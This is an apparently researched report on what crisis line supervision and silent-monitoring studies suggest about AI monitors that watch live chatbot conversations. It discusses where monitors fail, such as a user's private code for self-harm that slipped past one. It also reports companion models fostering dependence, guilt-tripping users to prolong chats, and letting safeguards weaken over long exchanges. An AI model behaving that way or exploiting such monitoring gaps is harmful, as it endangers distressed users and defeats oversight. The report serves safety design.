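# What crisis line supervision teaches about AI monitors that intervene in live conversations

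## What are crisis line supervision and AI conversation monitors?

A crisis line is a service that people in distress can phone, text or message online to reach a trained counselor. Supervisors advise the counselors on difficult conversations, sometimes listen in, and review conversations afterwards. Some companies that run AI chatbots have a similar arrangement. One AI model talks with the person, and another reads the conversation as it happens and can set off a warning, change the reply or bring in a human. The long experience of helplines might guide the designers of such systems, but each lesson needs checking because the two settings are only loosely alike.

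In this report, a *caller* is anyone who contacts a crisis line by phone, text or chat. A *user* is anyone talking with a *companion model*, which is the AI model that holds the conversation. It can be a virtual friend in a companion app, or a general chatbot such as ChatGPT when someone turns to it for comfort. A *monitor* is a separate AI model that reads the conversation live and can trigger an intervention, such as showing a helpline number on the screen.

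### A crisis call from answer to close

The main American crisis line is the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, named after its phone number. Its network of more than 200 local centers has received more than 25 million contacts since its launch, according to SAMHSA (2026), the federal agency that funds it. KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026) explains that the network routes a call to the nearest center, and to a national backup center if nobody nearby picks up.

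Suppose a woman calls the 988 Lifeline after losing her job. In the sequence the Lifeline publishes for callers, she hears a recorded menu and hold music, then a counselor answers, introduces himself and asks whether she is safe. He has to ask everyone whether they have had thoughts of suicide in the past few days and whether they have done anything today to harm themselves. 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024): Supplemental Guide* (2024) recommends raising these questions within roughly five minutes, or within five to seven messages in a text conversation, because an attempt already under way changes how the rest of the conversation should go.

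The woman says she has thought about suicide, so the counselor more fully assesses her desire to die, her intent, her capability and her "buffers", the things that hold her back. He listens to her story, asks about what is missing, and works with her on a safety plan that lists warning signs, things that help and people she can call. He offers a follow-up contact and they say goodbye. Most conversations end in a similar way. Pew Charitable Trusts' *What Happens When You Call 988* cites 988's own figure that nearly 98% of people who reach the line need no additional emergency services in that moment.

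988 Lifeline's *Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires a supervisor to be available at all hours to counselors who are unsure what to do about a caller at *imminent risk*. The Lifeline uses this term when a counselor judges that a person is likely to seriously harm or kill themselves very soon unless someone acts. For example, a caller would qualify if she says she wants to die, intends to kill herself tonight and is able to do so. The supervisor, who may not have heard any of the call, must be someone who regularly manages or trains staff. After any request for emergency services, a supervisor also reviews the decision, ideally within 72 hours, and looks for a less invasive course that the counselor could have taken.

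Supervision is less consistent in practice than in policy. Under Mental Health Minnesota's *988 Policies and Procedures*, counselors at this local center judge imminent risk in consultation with a supervisor "if available". In a small independent survey described in Crisis Crowd's *Author's Note*, only 41% of counselors felt they could always get a supervisor's help during a difficult call. The survey is too small to represent the whole network, but its result is consistent with the staffing shortages that about three in four call centers reported in a 2025 survey cited by KFF.

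In the arrangement above, the counselor has to recognize the difficulty and ask for help. A supervisor can also use *silent monitoring*, listening to a live conversation without taking part in it. For example, a trainer with a second headset might follow a new counselor's call while the caller hears only the counselor. Researchers have also used the technique, and 988 Lifeline's *Research and Evaluation* page lists a silent monitoring study that compared what helpers did on real calls with models of what helpers should do. A *private prompt* is advice that the counselor receives and the caller does not see, such as a note from the trainer that reads "ask whether anyone is with her". In a *takeover*, the trainer picks up the line and the counselor drops out.

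The emergency dispatcher works at a 911 center and becomes involved only when the crisis center asks for police, fire or ambulance services. Sending these services to someone who has not agreed or cannot agree, such as a caller who has lost consciousness, is an *involuntary emergency intervention*. After the dispatcher sends responders, the crisis center must find out whether they reached the caller. 988 Lifeline suggests that counselors stay on the line until responders have clearly arrived, or call the 911 center with a reference number to ask. Some emergency services refuse to confirm, and the crisis center must then document that it tried.

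The next helper is often a clinic or a mobile crisis team rather than an emergency crew. In a *warm transfer*, the counselor stays on the line with the caller until the next helper has answered and been briefed. In a *cold referral*, the counselor gives the caller a number or a link and leaves her to make contact herself. The choice affects *continuity of care*, which means that support continues and the caller's history is passed on when the helper changes or the conversation ends. For example, the person who calls her the next day already knows about her lost job and her safety plan.

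Crisis lines differ on when to send help without the caller's consent. Samaritans, a volunteer charity with more than 200 branches and locations across the UK and Ireland, tells callers that they are the experts on their own lives. Samaritans' *Contact a Samaritan* lists its exceptions to confidentiality, which include court orders, threats to other people, and children or adults at risk. For most adults in danger only from themselves, the relevant exception is that volunteers will call an ambulance if the caller "appears to be incapable of making rational decisions". A 988 counselor must request emergency help, with or without the caller's consent, if a caller at imminent risk will not or cannot secure her own safety and gentler options have failed. Samaritans volunteers also do not see the caller's number, and the charity can send help only if it has information that identifies the person.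 Given the same conversation, one service might send an ambulance while the other continues to listen, so anyone modeling a monitor on crisis lines has to choose which service's rules to follow.

### One message to a companion model

Suppose a user tells a companion model that he can't see the point of any of it anymore. The companion model starts writing a reply while the monitor reads the same message, often together with the earlier conversation.

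Because the monitor has to process every message, engineers tend to build it in two stages. The first is a small, fast classifier (a model that sorts text into categories), set to flag too many messages rather than too few. Flagged messages go to a slower, more capable model, which checks whether the danger is real or whether the user was exaggerating, speaking in metaphor or recalling something long past. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) and *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) both describe two-stage systems like this. Most messages pass the classifier, and the user never learns that they were checked.

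The designs respond differently if the slower model confirms the danger. The system that Areias and colleagues tested on simulated conversations gives the companion model written guidance before it replies. This is a private prompt, and the user sees only the reply. In Ash, the deployed mental health chatbot that Stamatis and colleagues studied, the monitor shows a banner with crisis resources and the conversation continues beneath it. Anthropic's chatbot Claude has a similar banner, which can offer helplines and a short safety plan, according to *Crisis helpline support in Claude*. This kind of banner is a cold referral. In a takeover, a different model or a person would answer the user's next message instead of the companion model.

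The companion model's replies may also be harmful. *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues, 2025) describes SHIELD, a prototype that reads the model's reply along with the user's message. It looks for replies that encourage dependence, use guilt to prolong the chat or turn the user away from other people, and it either lets the exchange pass or adds a warning. A crisis line supervisor also has to watch both sides of the conversation, since a caller can be at risk and a counselor can be handling the call badly.

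The software chain mostly lacks a dispatcher. OpenAI stated in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that it was not then referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. The nearest equivalent is a gentler, optional scheme described in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), which lets an adult user nominate a friend or relative in advance. If automated monitoring detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person. Trained staff then review the case, and if they agree, the contact receives a brief alert that includes none of the chat. OpenAI aims to finish the review in under an hour, which is a long time compared with how quickly a counselor can turn to a supervisor.

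### Why add a second observer?

Companies also train companion models to respond safely. Anthropic uses both training and a separate classifier, and describes them separately. Training rewards the model for appropriate answers, and standing instructions tell it how to handle sensitive subjects, so both shape its replies. The classifier behind the banner sits outside the model. Its designers can adjust how readily it fires without retraining the companion model, and it can do things that a reply cannot, such as alerting staff.

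The model in a conversation may be badly placed to judge it. OpenAI reported in 2025 that its safeguards could weaken over long exchanges. ChatGPT might point to a hotline when a user first mentioned suicide, but many messages later give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. Anthropic found a related problem when it had its models continue real conversations that older versions had sometimes handled poorly. A model treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them. Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately in 36% of these cases and its successor, Opus 4.5, did so in 91%, so better training can fix much of the problem.

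The cleanest experiment comes from outside mental health. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same mistake either in a user's message or in the model's own earlier text and changed nothing else. Across 14 open models, accuracy was on average 64.5% lower when the mistake appeared to be the model's own. A monitor might avoid this blind spot because it receives the companion model's words as someone else's. But the tasks were mostly arithmetic and logic, and appending "Wait" to the faulty text removed most of the gap without a second model. Models also caught only about 4% to 11% of the mistakes that models had made naturally when these were presented as someone else's. A second model helps less if it has the same gaps in knowledge as the first.

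The companion model can also catch what the monitor misses. In an audit of 20,000 Ash conversations, Stamatis and colleagues found 80 in which clinicians confirmed talk of suicide or self-harm that the monitor had not flagged. In 77 of them, the companion model had offered crisis resources anyway. One user had devised a private code of shapes and colors for self-harm and levels of risk, which the companion model interpreted correctly but the monitor did not react to. The audit did not count the dangers that the monitor caught and the companion model missed, so it does not show which is better at detecting danger. It does show that they miss different things, which is the best argument for having both.

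How much of the history each one reads also matters. Warning signs can be spread across separate chats that each look harmless. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a partial remedy: a specially trained model writes short safety notes about earlier conversations for ChatGPT to use later. A supervisor who joins a call halfway through needs a similar briefing.

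### Two ways of being wrong

A monitor can fail to intervene when it should, or it can raise a *false alarm*, which is an intervention made when the danger it was meant for is absent.

| | The monitor intervenes | The monitor does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Danger is present** | Correct alarm: a user who means to die tonight gets an offer of human help | Missed danger: the same user speaks in hints, and the chat runs on as before |
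| **Danger is absent** | False alarm: a user jokes that a deadline will be the death of him, and a crisis banner appears | Correct silence: the user makes the joke, and the conversation carries on |

Three measures summarize the table. Suppose a monitor checks 110 conversations, of which 10 are dangerous and 100 are safe. It flags 9 of the dangerous ones, so its *sensitivity*, the share of dangerous cases it flags, is 90%. It leaves 95 of the safe ones alone, so its *specificity*, the share of safe cases it leaves alone, is 95%. It has raised 14 alarms, 9 of them correct, so its *positive predictive value*, the share of alarms that are correct, is about 64%. Positive predictive value falls as dangerous conversations become rarer, even if the monitor doesn't change.

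Making a given monitor more sensitive moves conversations from the right-hand column to the left in both rows, so it misses fewer dangers but raises more false alarms. A conversation's row depends on somebody's judgment. Areias and colleagues counted a conversation as dangerous if at least one of the psychologists reading it saw a risk that called for action, and a stricter rule would have moved some conversations to the bottom row.

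A correct alarm can still lead to a poor response. The same psychologists graded replies separately for doing too little and for doing too much, because a list of phone numbers may not be enough for someone in immediate danger, and an urgent crisis script may drive away someone who wanted to talk about an old grief. Crisis lines have had to make these choices with people in every role. What does their experience imply about when a software monitor should step in, how it should do so, and what should happen for the user afterward?

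## What did researchers find when they listened to crisis calls?

In 2003 and 2004, the suicide researcher Brian Mishara and his colleagues silently monitored calls to 1-800-SUICIDE, an American network older than the 988 Lifeline, to find out what counselors actually did, as opposed to what policy said they should do. *Comparing Models of Helper Behavior to Actual Practice in Telephone Crisis Intervention* (Mishara, Chagnon and colleagues, 2007) reports on 2,611 calls to 14 centers. Mishara and eight co-authors later put the number of centers at 16, in the background paper to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline's (now the 988 Lifeline's) *Policy for Helping Callers at Imminent Risk of Suicide* (2010), but 14 is safer to use because it comes from the original study.

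### What the listeners rated

The researchers first used published research and a survey of crisis centers to work out what a good call should look like, and they arrived at two models. In active listening, the counselor reflects the caller's words and feelings back to her and lets her lead. In collaborative problem solving, the counselor and caller define the problem together and look for ways to address it.

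Listeners heard each call from beginning to end. They scored the caller's mood at the start and end of the call, as well as the counselor's behavior. They also noted whether the counselor asked where the caller was, whether anyone sent police, an ambulance or an outreach team, whether the caller knew that help was coming, and whether she stayed on the line until it came. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, a systematic review by Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner (2020), reports that different listeners' scores for the counselors agreed closely.

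The researchers looked at the 1,431 calls they classed as crisis calls to see which counselor behaviors went with better results. Callers tended to finish in a better state, and hung up less often, when the counselor showed empathy and respect, made good contact, took a supportive approach and worked on the problem with them. Active listening had no measurable relation to how calls turned out.

It is hard to tell how much of this is cause and effect. The same listeners scored both people on the call, so a counselor's kindness may have led them to score the caller as calmer. It is also easier to be warm toward someone who is already calming down.

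A later randomized trial led by Madelyn Gould of Columbia University gives firmer evidence, and Hoffberg and colleagues consider it the most robust study of what happens during a call. Crisis centers received a suicide intervention course at staggered times, so listeners could compare trained counselors with those still waiting for it. Across 1,507 calls, the odds that a caller seemed less suicidal by the end were 74% higher with a trained counselor. Trained counselors explored reasons for living more often, but did not ask more often about plans, intent or earlier attempts.

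Those questions were also the weak point in Mishara's study. Jaycox, Ramchand and colleagues note in *RAND's Silent Monitoring Protocol for Assessing Suicide Crisis Line Call Content* that counselors established a good initial rapport in 81% of the calls. But counselors did not ask roughly half of the callers whether they were having suicidal thoughts. Among callers who reported such thoughts, counselors did not ask 46% whether they had a plan. About 16% of calls fell below the researchers' minimum standard, for example because the counselor showed no empathy or respect. In four calls the counselor told the caller to go ahead and kill himself.

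The centers' paperwork could not have revealed this. Every center had accreditation from the American Association of Suicidology or an equivalent body. The association required centers to have a policy for intervening in life-threatening crises, but it did not monitor or spot-check centers after certifying them.

### Thirty-three attempts in progress

The researchers looked closely at calls in which a suicide attempt was already under way. They first classed more than 180 calls as attempts, then kept only the 33 they had no reasonable doubt about. One would expect the counselor on such a call to either persuade the caller to stop or send help. The National Suicide Prevention Lifeline paper describes how the 33 calls ended.

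| What happened by the end of the call | Calls |
|---|---|
| The center sent emergency services | 6 |
| The caller relented, and either stopped or did not go ahead | 8 |
| The caller refused the help on offer, and the center apparently sent none | 9 |
| The counselor made no effort to stop the attempt or send help | 10 |

Of the six callers the center sent help to, three stayed on the phone until it arrived and three hung up first. The eight who relented all made a promise before the call ended, such as to call again, to take a call from the center or not to harm themselves. In the other 19 calls, or 58%, the listeners heard nothing that reduced the danger.

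Counselors made two kinds of mistakes in those 19 calls. In nine of them, the counselor offered help and then took the caller's refusal as final. This went against the centers' policy, which required counselors to send help when a life was in danger. Respect for a caller's choices is still a serious principle, and Samaritans builds its service around something close to it.

In at least one of the remaining ten calls, the counselor seems not to have recognized the danger. A woman who had already begun a suicide attempt and said she wanted to die became less and less coherent over an hour. The counselor told her to go to sleep and call back later, repeated this after she had stopped responding, and hung up. Four other callers hung up while apparently still on the verge of an attempt. Two more calls ended with the caller's attempt still under way, two callers seemed to have lost touch with reality,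 and one man told the counselor where he was and what he was about to do.

A second observer could probably have helped the counselor who missed the danger, since someone else on the line might have understood why the woman's speech was changing. An alert would have helped less with the counselor who knew about the danger but believed that the caller had a right to refuse an ambulance. He needed a clear rule, or a supervisor with the authority to overrule him. The same distinction probably applies to software, although nobody has tested this. If a companion model has already detected that a user is in danger and is responding badly, a monitor that only reports the danger to it adds very little.

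It is also unknown how many of the 33 callers died. The listeners could only hear the calls, so they could not confirm that callers were doing what they described, and they did not learn what happened after the calls ended.

### Other centers, other methods

A second study from the same years used a different method at eight centers and found something similar, which makes it less likely that Mishara's team just happened to monitor an unusually poor group of centers. In *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 2* (Gould, Kalafat and colleagues, 2007), counselors asked callers a short set of standard questions near the beginning and end of the call, then reported what they had done. No researchers listened in. Of the 1,085 suicidal callers the counselors assessed, 88 had taken some action to kill themselves immediately before calling. The counselors reported not sending emergency services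 in 54 of these 88 cases (61%).

That figure needs some care. The National Suicide Prevention Lifeline paper points out that some of the 88 callers had done less dangerous things than others, and that a gentler response may have been reasonable for them. The study also missed many of the people in most danger. *Hotline Evaluation and Linkage Project Category II*, the researchers' own summary of the project (Kalafat, Gould and Munfakh, 2005), reports that counselors assessed only 52% of eligible callers, and that high suicide risk was the reason for about a quarter of the omissions. Counselors presumably sent ambulances to a larger share of those high-risk callers, so the true share of callers who received no emergency help may be lower than 61%.

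The same project shows that counselors can miss suicidal thoughts. They had classed another 1,617 callers as distressed but not suicidal. Interviewers reached 801 of them about two weeks later, and 94 said they had had suicidal thoughts since the call. Fifty-two of the 94 said they had already felt suicidal when they phoned. Of those 52, 27 remembered telling the counselor, 17 said they had not, and the rest could not remember.

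A silent listener might have caught what the 27 callers said, but somebody would have had to ask the 17 who said nothing. A monitor that reads a chat presumably has the same limitation. It can pick up hints but cannot flag a thought that the user never expresses, so it may find nothing unless the companion model asks.

The help a caller received also depended on which center answered. Four centers gave the Lifeline their records for 42,242 calls from 2007. They sent emergency services on 2.4% of calls overall, but the rate was 0.5% at one center (44 of 9,707 calls) and 8.5% at another (280 of 3,283). Some of this difference may be justified, since one center may have had more callers in acute danger or fewer local services to try before calling the police. But a nearly nineteenfold difference is hard to explain unless the centers also had different ideas about when to send help.

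By 2014 the Lifeline had adopted common standards, but practice was still uneven. Ramchand, Jaycox and colleagues (2016), in *Characteristics and Proximal Outcomes of Calls Made to Suicide Crisis Hotlines in California*, listened to 241 live calls at ten crisis lines, some of which belonged to the Lifeline network. They worked for the research organization RAND, which was evaluating the state's spending on suicide prevention. Callers had similar backgrounds and concerns across the lines, but the share at risk of suicide ranged from 3% to 57%. The researchers heard only about 24 calls per line, so chance could account for part of that range.

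The averages in *Suicide Prevention Hotlines in California* (Acosta, Whitley and colleagues, 2017) are more reliable. The Lifeline recommended asking every caller three questions about suicide. Counselors asked 69% of callers whether they were thinking about suicide now, 25% whether they had thought about it recently and 21% whether they had ever attempted it. Just under half of callers sounded less distressed at the end of the call, and most of the others sounded about the same.

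The counselors knew that someone might be listening, so they may well have asked about suicide less often on ordinary days. Centers in the Lifeline network asked 77% of callers about current suicidal thoughts, compared with 52% at other centers. The network's standards may have caused the difference, or better-run centers may have been more likely to join.

These studies give good reason to doubt that a written policy describes what happens in conversations. Counselors' own reports can't fully show what happens either. *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2016) uses forms collected in 2012, after the Lifeline had introduced its policy on imminent risk, on 491 calls that counselors judged to involve such a risk. The forms help show what counselors do once they have recognized the danger, but a counselor who missed it, like the one who told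 a fading caller to go to sleep, would probably never have filled one in.

AI companies also publish rules for how their models should respond to users in distress. If the experience of crisis lines carries over, these rules are weak evidence of how the models actually respond until somebody has examined a fair sample of real conversations, as Stamatis and colleagues did with the chatbot Ash. Software might follow its instructions more consistently than hundreds of volunteers do, but OpenAI has reported that its safeguards could weaken during long chats, which suggests that models can depart from their instructions too.

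### Listening without a way to act

Mishara's team had not expected to hear people in mortal danger receive no help. The network had an emergency procedure and a simple way to find a caller's number and location. The researchers were there only to listen, and they had a confidentiality agreement with the callers.

The researchers then heard two calls in which the caller could have died and the counselor appeared to do nothing about it. After the second, they asked the project's research ethics committee for permission to break confidentiality and call for emergency help themselves when they were sure that a caller might die very soon, that responders could find the caller, and that the center had not started a rescue. According to Hoffberg and colleagues, the research team started an emergency rescue in two cases where the counselor had failed to do so.

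The proposed rule left it to the center to act first and did not allow the researchers to intervene on suspicion alone. But a listener who waits to be sure that the center will do nothing may act too late.

RAND's researchers agreed on a procedure before they began. Jaycox and colleagues explain that a listener who heard an imminent risk that was still unresolved at the end of a call could speak to a supervisor at the center. They borrowed this arrangement from the protocol for Gould's training trial. The listener then recorded the result on a form, which had a box for each of these possibilities:

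- The center was already starting a rescue.
- The listener's warning prompted one.
- The center was unable to carry one out.
- The center did not send help without the caller's consent.
- The center decided against it for some other reason.

Under this arrangement the listener passed a warning to someone who had the authority to act and knew the center's procedures, so he did not have to call an ambulance or speak to the caller himself. The center could still refuse, but the form would then show that it had received the warning and its reason for refusing.

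An agreed procedure also depends on listeners judging the same call in the same way. When two RAND raters scored the same 18 calls, they agreed 80% of the time on the items about current suicidal thoughts. Their agreement on the caller's distress at the start of the call was 0.92, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. It was only 0.56 on whether the counselor showed empathy and 0.37 on whether he was respectful. The test was small, and Mishara's listeners reportedly agreed much more about counselors, but the results suggest that people may find it easier to agree that a caller is upset than that a counselor is handling her badly. Designers who want a monitor to judge a companion model's replies, as SHIELD does, should first check whether human raters can agree on those judgments.

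A company that monitors conversations will sooner or later have a record showing that its software detected a user in danger. If nobody has decided who receives the alarm, what that person may do, or what happens if they do nothing, the company will be in much the same position as Mishara's team after the second call, except that it may be monitoring millions of conversations. The crisis line studies support deciding this in advance, but they do not show which procedure works best, because no one compared RAND's with Mishara's or any other.

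### What is known about deaths

Some of these calls likely saved lives. The National Suicide Prevention Lifeline paper draws that conclusion from calls in which emergency services went to someone whose attempt was under way. Whether crisis lines reduce suicide overall is much harder to answer, and the research on it is weak.

Hoffberg and colleagues found 33 studies of crisis line effectiveness published between 1990 and 2018. They judged 80% of them at high risk of bias, and only two were randomized trials. About half measured outcomes only during the call or at its end. Many excluded the callers at highest risk, whom a supervisor would most need to help.

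Studies that tried to follow callers for longer often lost most of them. One study of 1,206 calls to suicide prevention centers in Quebec had results a week later for only 8.7% of the original sample. During the calls, the urgency of the caller's suicidal thoughts did not change in 76% of cases, fell in 16%, and rose in about 8%.

The only study in the review with a low risk of bias shows why deaths are difficult to interpret. Researchers in Hong Kong matched the records of a helpline for older people against coroners' records. The helpline's users died by suicide 2.6 times as often as other older people. People in greater danger are more likely to seek help, so the higher rate does not mean that the helpline harmed them. A fair comparison would need people at similar risk who did not use the helpline, and they are hard to find.

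*Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* (Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2026) is a newer review that covers some of the same studies as Hoffberg and colleagues but is somewhat more encouraging. It includes 24 studies of services for suicidal adults published from 2005 onward, most of them on phone or text crisis lines. Callers and texters consistently became less distressed and less suicidal, but the evidence was mainly about short-term effects, and the reviewers called for longer follow-up and more randomized trials.

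Callers are much more positive. Gould (2025) reports in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline* that nearly 98% of the suicidal callers interviewed said their call had helped, and 88.1% said it had stopped them from killing themselves. These answers deserve some weight because callers know things about their own state of mind that no listener can hear. But the answers come only from people who survived and agreed to an interview.

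Mishara's team and RAND used listeners to measure calls, and Gould's randomized trial tested a training course, but none of them compared calls that had a live supervisor with similar calls that did not. Such a study could show fairly quickly whether supervised counselors ask more of the right questions or miss fewer attempts in progress. A study would have to be far larger, with long follow-up, to show whether fewer callers die.

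## When does a crisis line escalate, and who decides?

The calls that Mishara's team overheard helped persuade the Lifeline that its centers needed a common rule on when to send help. The National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (2010) says that its committees approved the first policy in January 2008, and every center had to follow it from January 31, 2012. The Lifeline replaced that policy with the Suicide Safety Policy in December 2022 and revised the new one in June 2024.

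The Lifeline planned to review that version by May 27, 2026, but no revision seems to have appeared. In late November 2026, its research page still listed the 2024 update as the latest. The previous revision was also late, finished six months after the review date of December 27, 2023 set for the 2022 version. Vibrant Emotional Health, the nonprofit that runs the network, will probably write the next version too, since it won a contract in May 2026 to continue for another five years, according to Open Minds' *SAMHSA Awards $255 Million To Vibrant Emotional Health* (2026).

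### The policy as a series of decisions

Under the 988 Lifeline's current policy, a counselor works through these steps:

1. He asks the two required questions about suicidal thoughts and self-harm. He can use his own words, but the answers must cover the past few days, the present moment and any attempt she has already made.
2. If she has had suicidal thoughts, he assesses her desire to die, her intent, her capability and her buffers.
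3. If she has harmed herself that day, he finds out whether she is safe right now and whether a suicide attempt is in progress.
4. If she is at imminent risk or has begun an attempt, he tries to get her to take part in keeping herself safe.
5. He looks for the least invasive step that would be enough.
6. If she will not or cannot secure her own safety, or an attempt is already under way, he must request emergency services with or without her consent.

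Counselors can use buffers in step 4, although buffers are not part of the definition of imminent risk. *Implementation of Safety Planning at 988 Crisis Centers in Missouri* (Shields, Adams and colleagues, 2025) quotes a counselor who might build a safety plan around a caller's pet if the pet was the caller's main reason to stay alive.

The least invasive step depends on what is available. Having a sister stay the night is less invasive than a visit from a mobile crisis team, which is usually less invasive than one from the police. Centers must find out about local alternatives to 911 and seek a formal agreement with any mobile crisis team in their area. If there is no such team, counselors have one fewer option to try before the police, and the center must document how it is encouraging local agencies to fill the gap.

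Sending an ambulance is less invasive when the caller agrees to it, but she has to agree freely. Under the 988 Lifeline's guide, an emergency intervention is voluntary only if the caller asked for it or agreed to it without coercion. If a counselor told her that an ambulance would be sent whether or not she agreed, the intervention would presumably not count as voluntary.

Attempts in progress are harder to fit into this sequence. The first policy exempted them from the last-resort rule and required counselors to arrange medical care as soon as possible. The current policy still requires counselors to send help, but its guide adds that they must work on the caller's immediate safety before starting any emergency intervention. This makes sense if the caller can still move away from the danger, but it could delay help too long if she is losing consciousness. The policy doesn't limit how long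 counselors can spend on this step.

Critics doubt that the 2022 rewrite changed much. Jess Stohlmann-Rainey, a former crisis line director, acknowledged in an interview with Mad in America, a website critical of mainstream psychiatry, that the Lifeline had dropped the term "active rescue", but thought the policy worked much the same way. *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (Drapeau, 2024), a paper published by Vibrant, reports that centers sent emergency services on 2.1% of calls in the 2018 fiscal year and on 2.0% of nearly two million calls from 2020 to 2023. Most of the later calls came before the new policy, so these rates don't yet show whether it made a difference.

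The first policy may have made a bigger difference. Gould's team collected forms from counselors in 2012, soon after the policy took effect. Counselors reported that emergency services went to about 77% of callers with an attempt in progress. In her earlier study, the figure was 39% for callers who had just taken some action to kill themselves. The two groups are not identical, and the 2012 forms leave out any danger that counselors missed, but the gap is large enough that some of it probably reflects a real improvement.

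### Who has the authority to send help?

*Suicide Prevention* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, explains that the national policy leaves much of this to the independent local centers. Each center must write down how counselors can reach a supervisor and when they have to do so.

When the Lifeline wrote its first policy, someone on the steering committee suggested that a supervisor should approve every rescue in advance. Most members rejected this because it could delay a decision when a life was at stake. The policy instead recommended that supervisors advise or review before, during or after a rescue. A supervisor who had not taken part in the decision was to hear about it soon afterward. Supervisors did not have to be in the building, as long as counselors could phone them.

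Under the current policy, by contrast, centers should "ideally" direct counselors to get a supervisor's approval before they request emergency services, although the Lifeline does not require it. The policy gives no reason for the change, but the change fits with a greater emphasis on avoiding unwanted police visits.

A supervisor who has not been listening to the call needs time to hear what has happened, and a caller in the middle of an attempt may not have that time. But nobody can undo a police visit, and a frightened counselor may not be the best person to decide on one alone.

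Some centers reduce the delay by having two people work at once. *Voices from the Field* (Scaffidi, Reuland and colleagues, 2026) quotes Neil Olson, formerly of Crisis Connections in Washington State, describing a counselor who stays on the phone with the caller while a clinician explains the situation to 911. If the second person is already involved, asking for approval should add very little delay. A counselor told Shields and colleagues that staff at one Missouri center have to consult before they contact any emergency service, and that they use the consultation to check whether they have done everything they can to make a safety plan with the caller.

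### What does the supervisor check afterward?

The Lifeline's guide provides a template with eleven boxes for the review that follows every request for emergency services, even one that the caller agreed to.

Two boxes on engagement cover whether the counselor established rapport and whether he discussed the caller's suicidal thoughts or behavior with her. Three more cover the assessment. The reviewer checks that it was thorough, that the caller was at imminent risk or had begun a life-threatening attempt, and that the notes accurately record the conversation and what staff told each other while deciding.

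The other six boxes test whether the counselor could have done something less invasive:

- He listened to the caller's story and tried to calm the situation without an emergency intervention.
- He assessed whether she was willing and able to take action for her own safety.
- He tried to develop a safety plan with her.
- He tried to include her wishes, and explored whether she had a psychiatric advance directive, a legal document in which a person states in advance how she wants to be treated in a crisis.
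- He exhausted all the other options.
- He tried to get her consent to the emergency services.

Below the boxes, the reviewer describes what the counselor did, gives feedback and notes whether the counselor needs more training. The Lifeline recommends that everyone involved in the decision take part in the review, which it describes as a chance to reflect in a supportive setting once the stress has passed. The Lifeline also wants someone to account for the decision when a caller has lost her right to choose.

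The reviewer judges the decision by what the staff knew at the time. The form defines imminent risk as something the staff believed based on the information they had gathered. If responders arrive to find the caller safe, the counselor may still have made the right decision. This principle is useful for anyone counting a monitor's false alarms, because the outcome alone doesn't show whether a decision was good.

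The form has a serious gap, however, because centers have to complete it only when they request emergency services. If a counselor accepts a refusal that he should have overridden, the national policy does not require any review of the call. Almost all the boxes are meant to prevent centers from sending help too readily, and none covers sending it too late. Yet the Lifeline first wrote a policy because counselors were doing too little. Some centers review more calls than the policy requires. The Missouri counselor with the consultation rule said that supervisors at her center also review live calls and calls involving a high risk of death, whether or not anyone sent an ambulance.

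### How far do counselors bend the rules?

Shields and colleagues surveyed 97 people at Missouri's six 988 centers in 2023 and interviewed 28 of them. A second paper by much the same team, apparently based on the same interviews, looks at how counselors used their own judgment. According to WashU Brown School's *As 988 transformed crisis care, counselors balanced new rules with professional judgment*, the interviewees were seven managers and 21 counselors. Some counselors let calls run past the recommended length or adapted safety plans when the standard version did not suit the caller. The second paper's lead author, Theresa Anasti, thought these counselors "weren't necessarily 'breaking rules'" but using their expertise.

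Counselors had good reasons to adapt the procedure. One said that callers can become nervous when a counselor reaches the emergency section of a safety plan, because they hear "emergency" and think of a hospital. A caller who is afraid of being sent there may insist that she is fine, so following the procedure too rigidly can make the assessment less accurate. Supervisors often let counselors interpret ambiguous situations themselves, and the counselors appreciated it. But one interviewee complained that some colleagues read from the template and felt that a bad result was not their fault.

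Missouri's counselors described being flexible mostly in how they talk to callers and plan with them. They consistently treated police as a last resort, so this flexibility doesn't show that they also improvise about when to call the police. The interviewees volunteered after managers forwarded an invitation, so people who were comfortable with their center's methods may have been more likely to take part.

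*The 2023 CrisisCrowd Crisis Counselor Survey* (Fichter, 2024) includes less satisfied counselors, and only 41% of respondents always found it easy to reach a supervisor. It covers 47 counselors at 20 American crisis centers, 35 of whom had answered 988 contacts. The organizers recruited them through social media and by searching for job titles on LinkedIn, so the survey shows the range of experiences better than how common each one is.

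Before the first policy took effect, 99% of 130 centers had told the Lifeline that supervisors were available during all hours of operation. This does not necessarily contradict the counselors, because a supervisor on duty may be helping someone else when a counselor needs advice.

Some counselors praised their center's restraint in using involuntary interventions, while others thought theirs sent police too readily. At two 988 centers, colleagues gave opposite answers when Fichter asked whether their center always tells callers that first responders are coming.

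The survey also suggests that requiring a supervisor's approval does not always prevent unnecessary interventions. One counselor described "countless times defending the least restrictive intervention" to supervisors and colleagues, who in the counselor's view often called the police for their own comfort. Another felt forced to send emergency services when it would do more harm than good. A nervous supervisor can make an unnecessary intervention more likely, and the national policy does not specify whose decision stands when the supervisor and counselor disagree.

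National data would be a better guide than a few dozen counselors, but the data are unreliable. Drapeau found that some centers submitted two different sets of figures for the same month. A few reported answering calls in a month when they had received none. Centers also recorded imminent risk and emergency dispatches separately, so it is unclear how far the two overlap. In one group of 33 centers, counselors classed 5,017 calls as involving imminent risk but recorded 22,206 in which they had reduced the risk enough to avoid a rescue. Perhaps some counselors stopped counting callers as at imminent risk once they had calmed down, while others did not.

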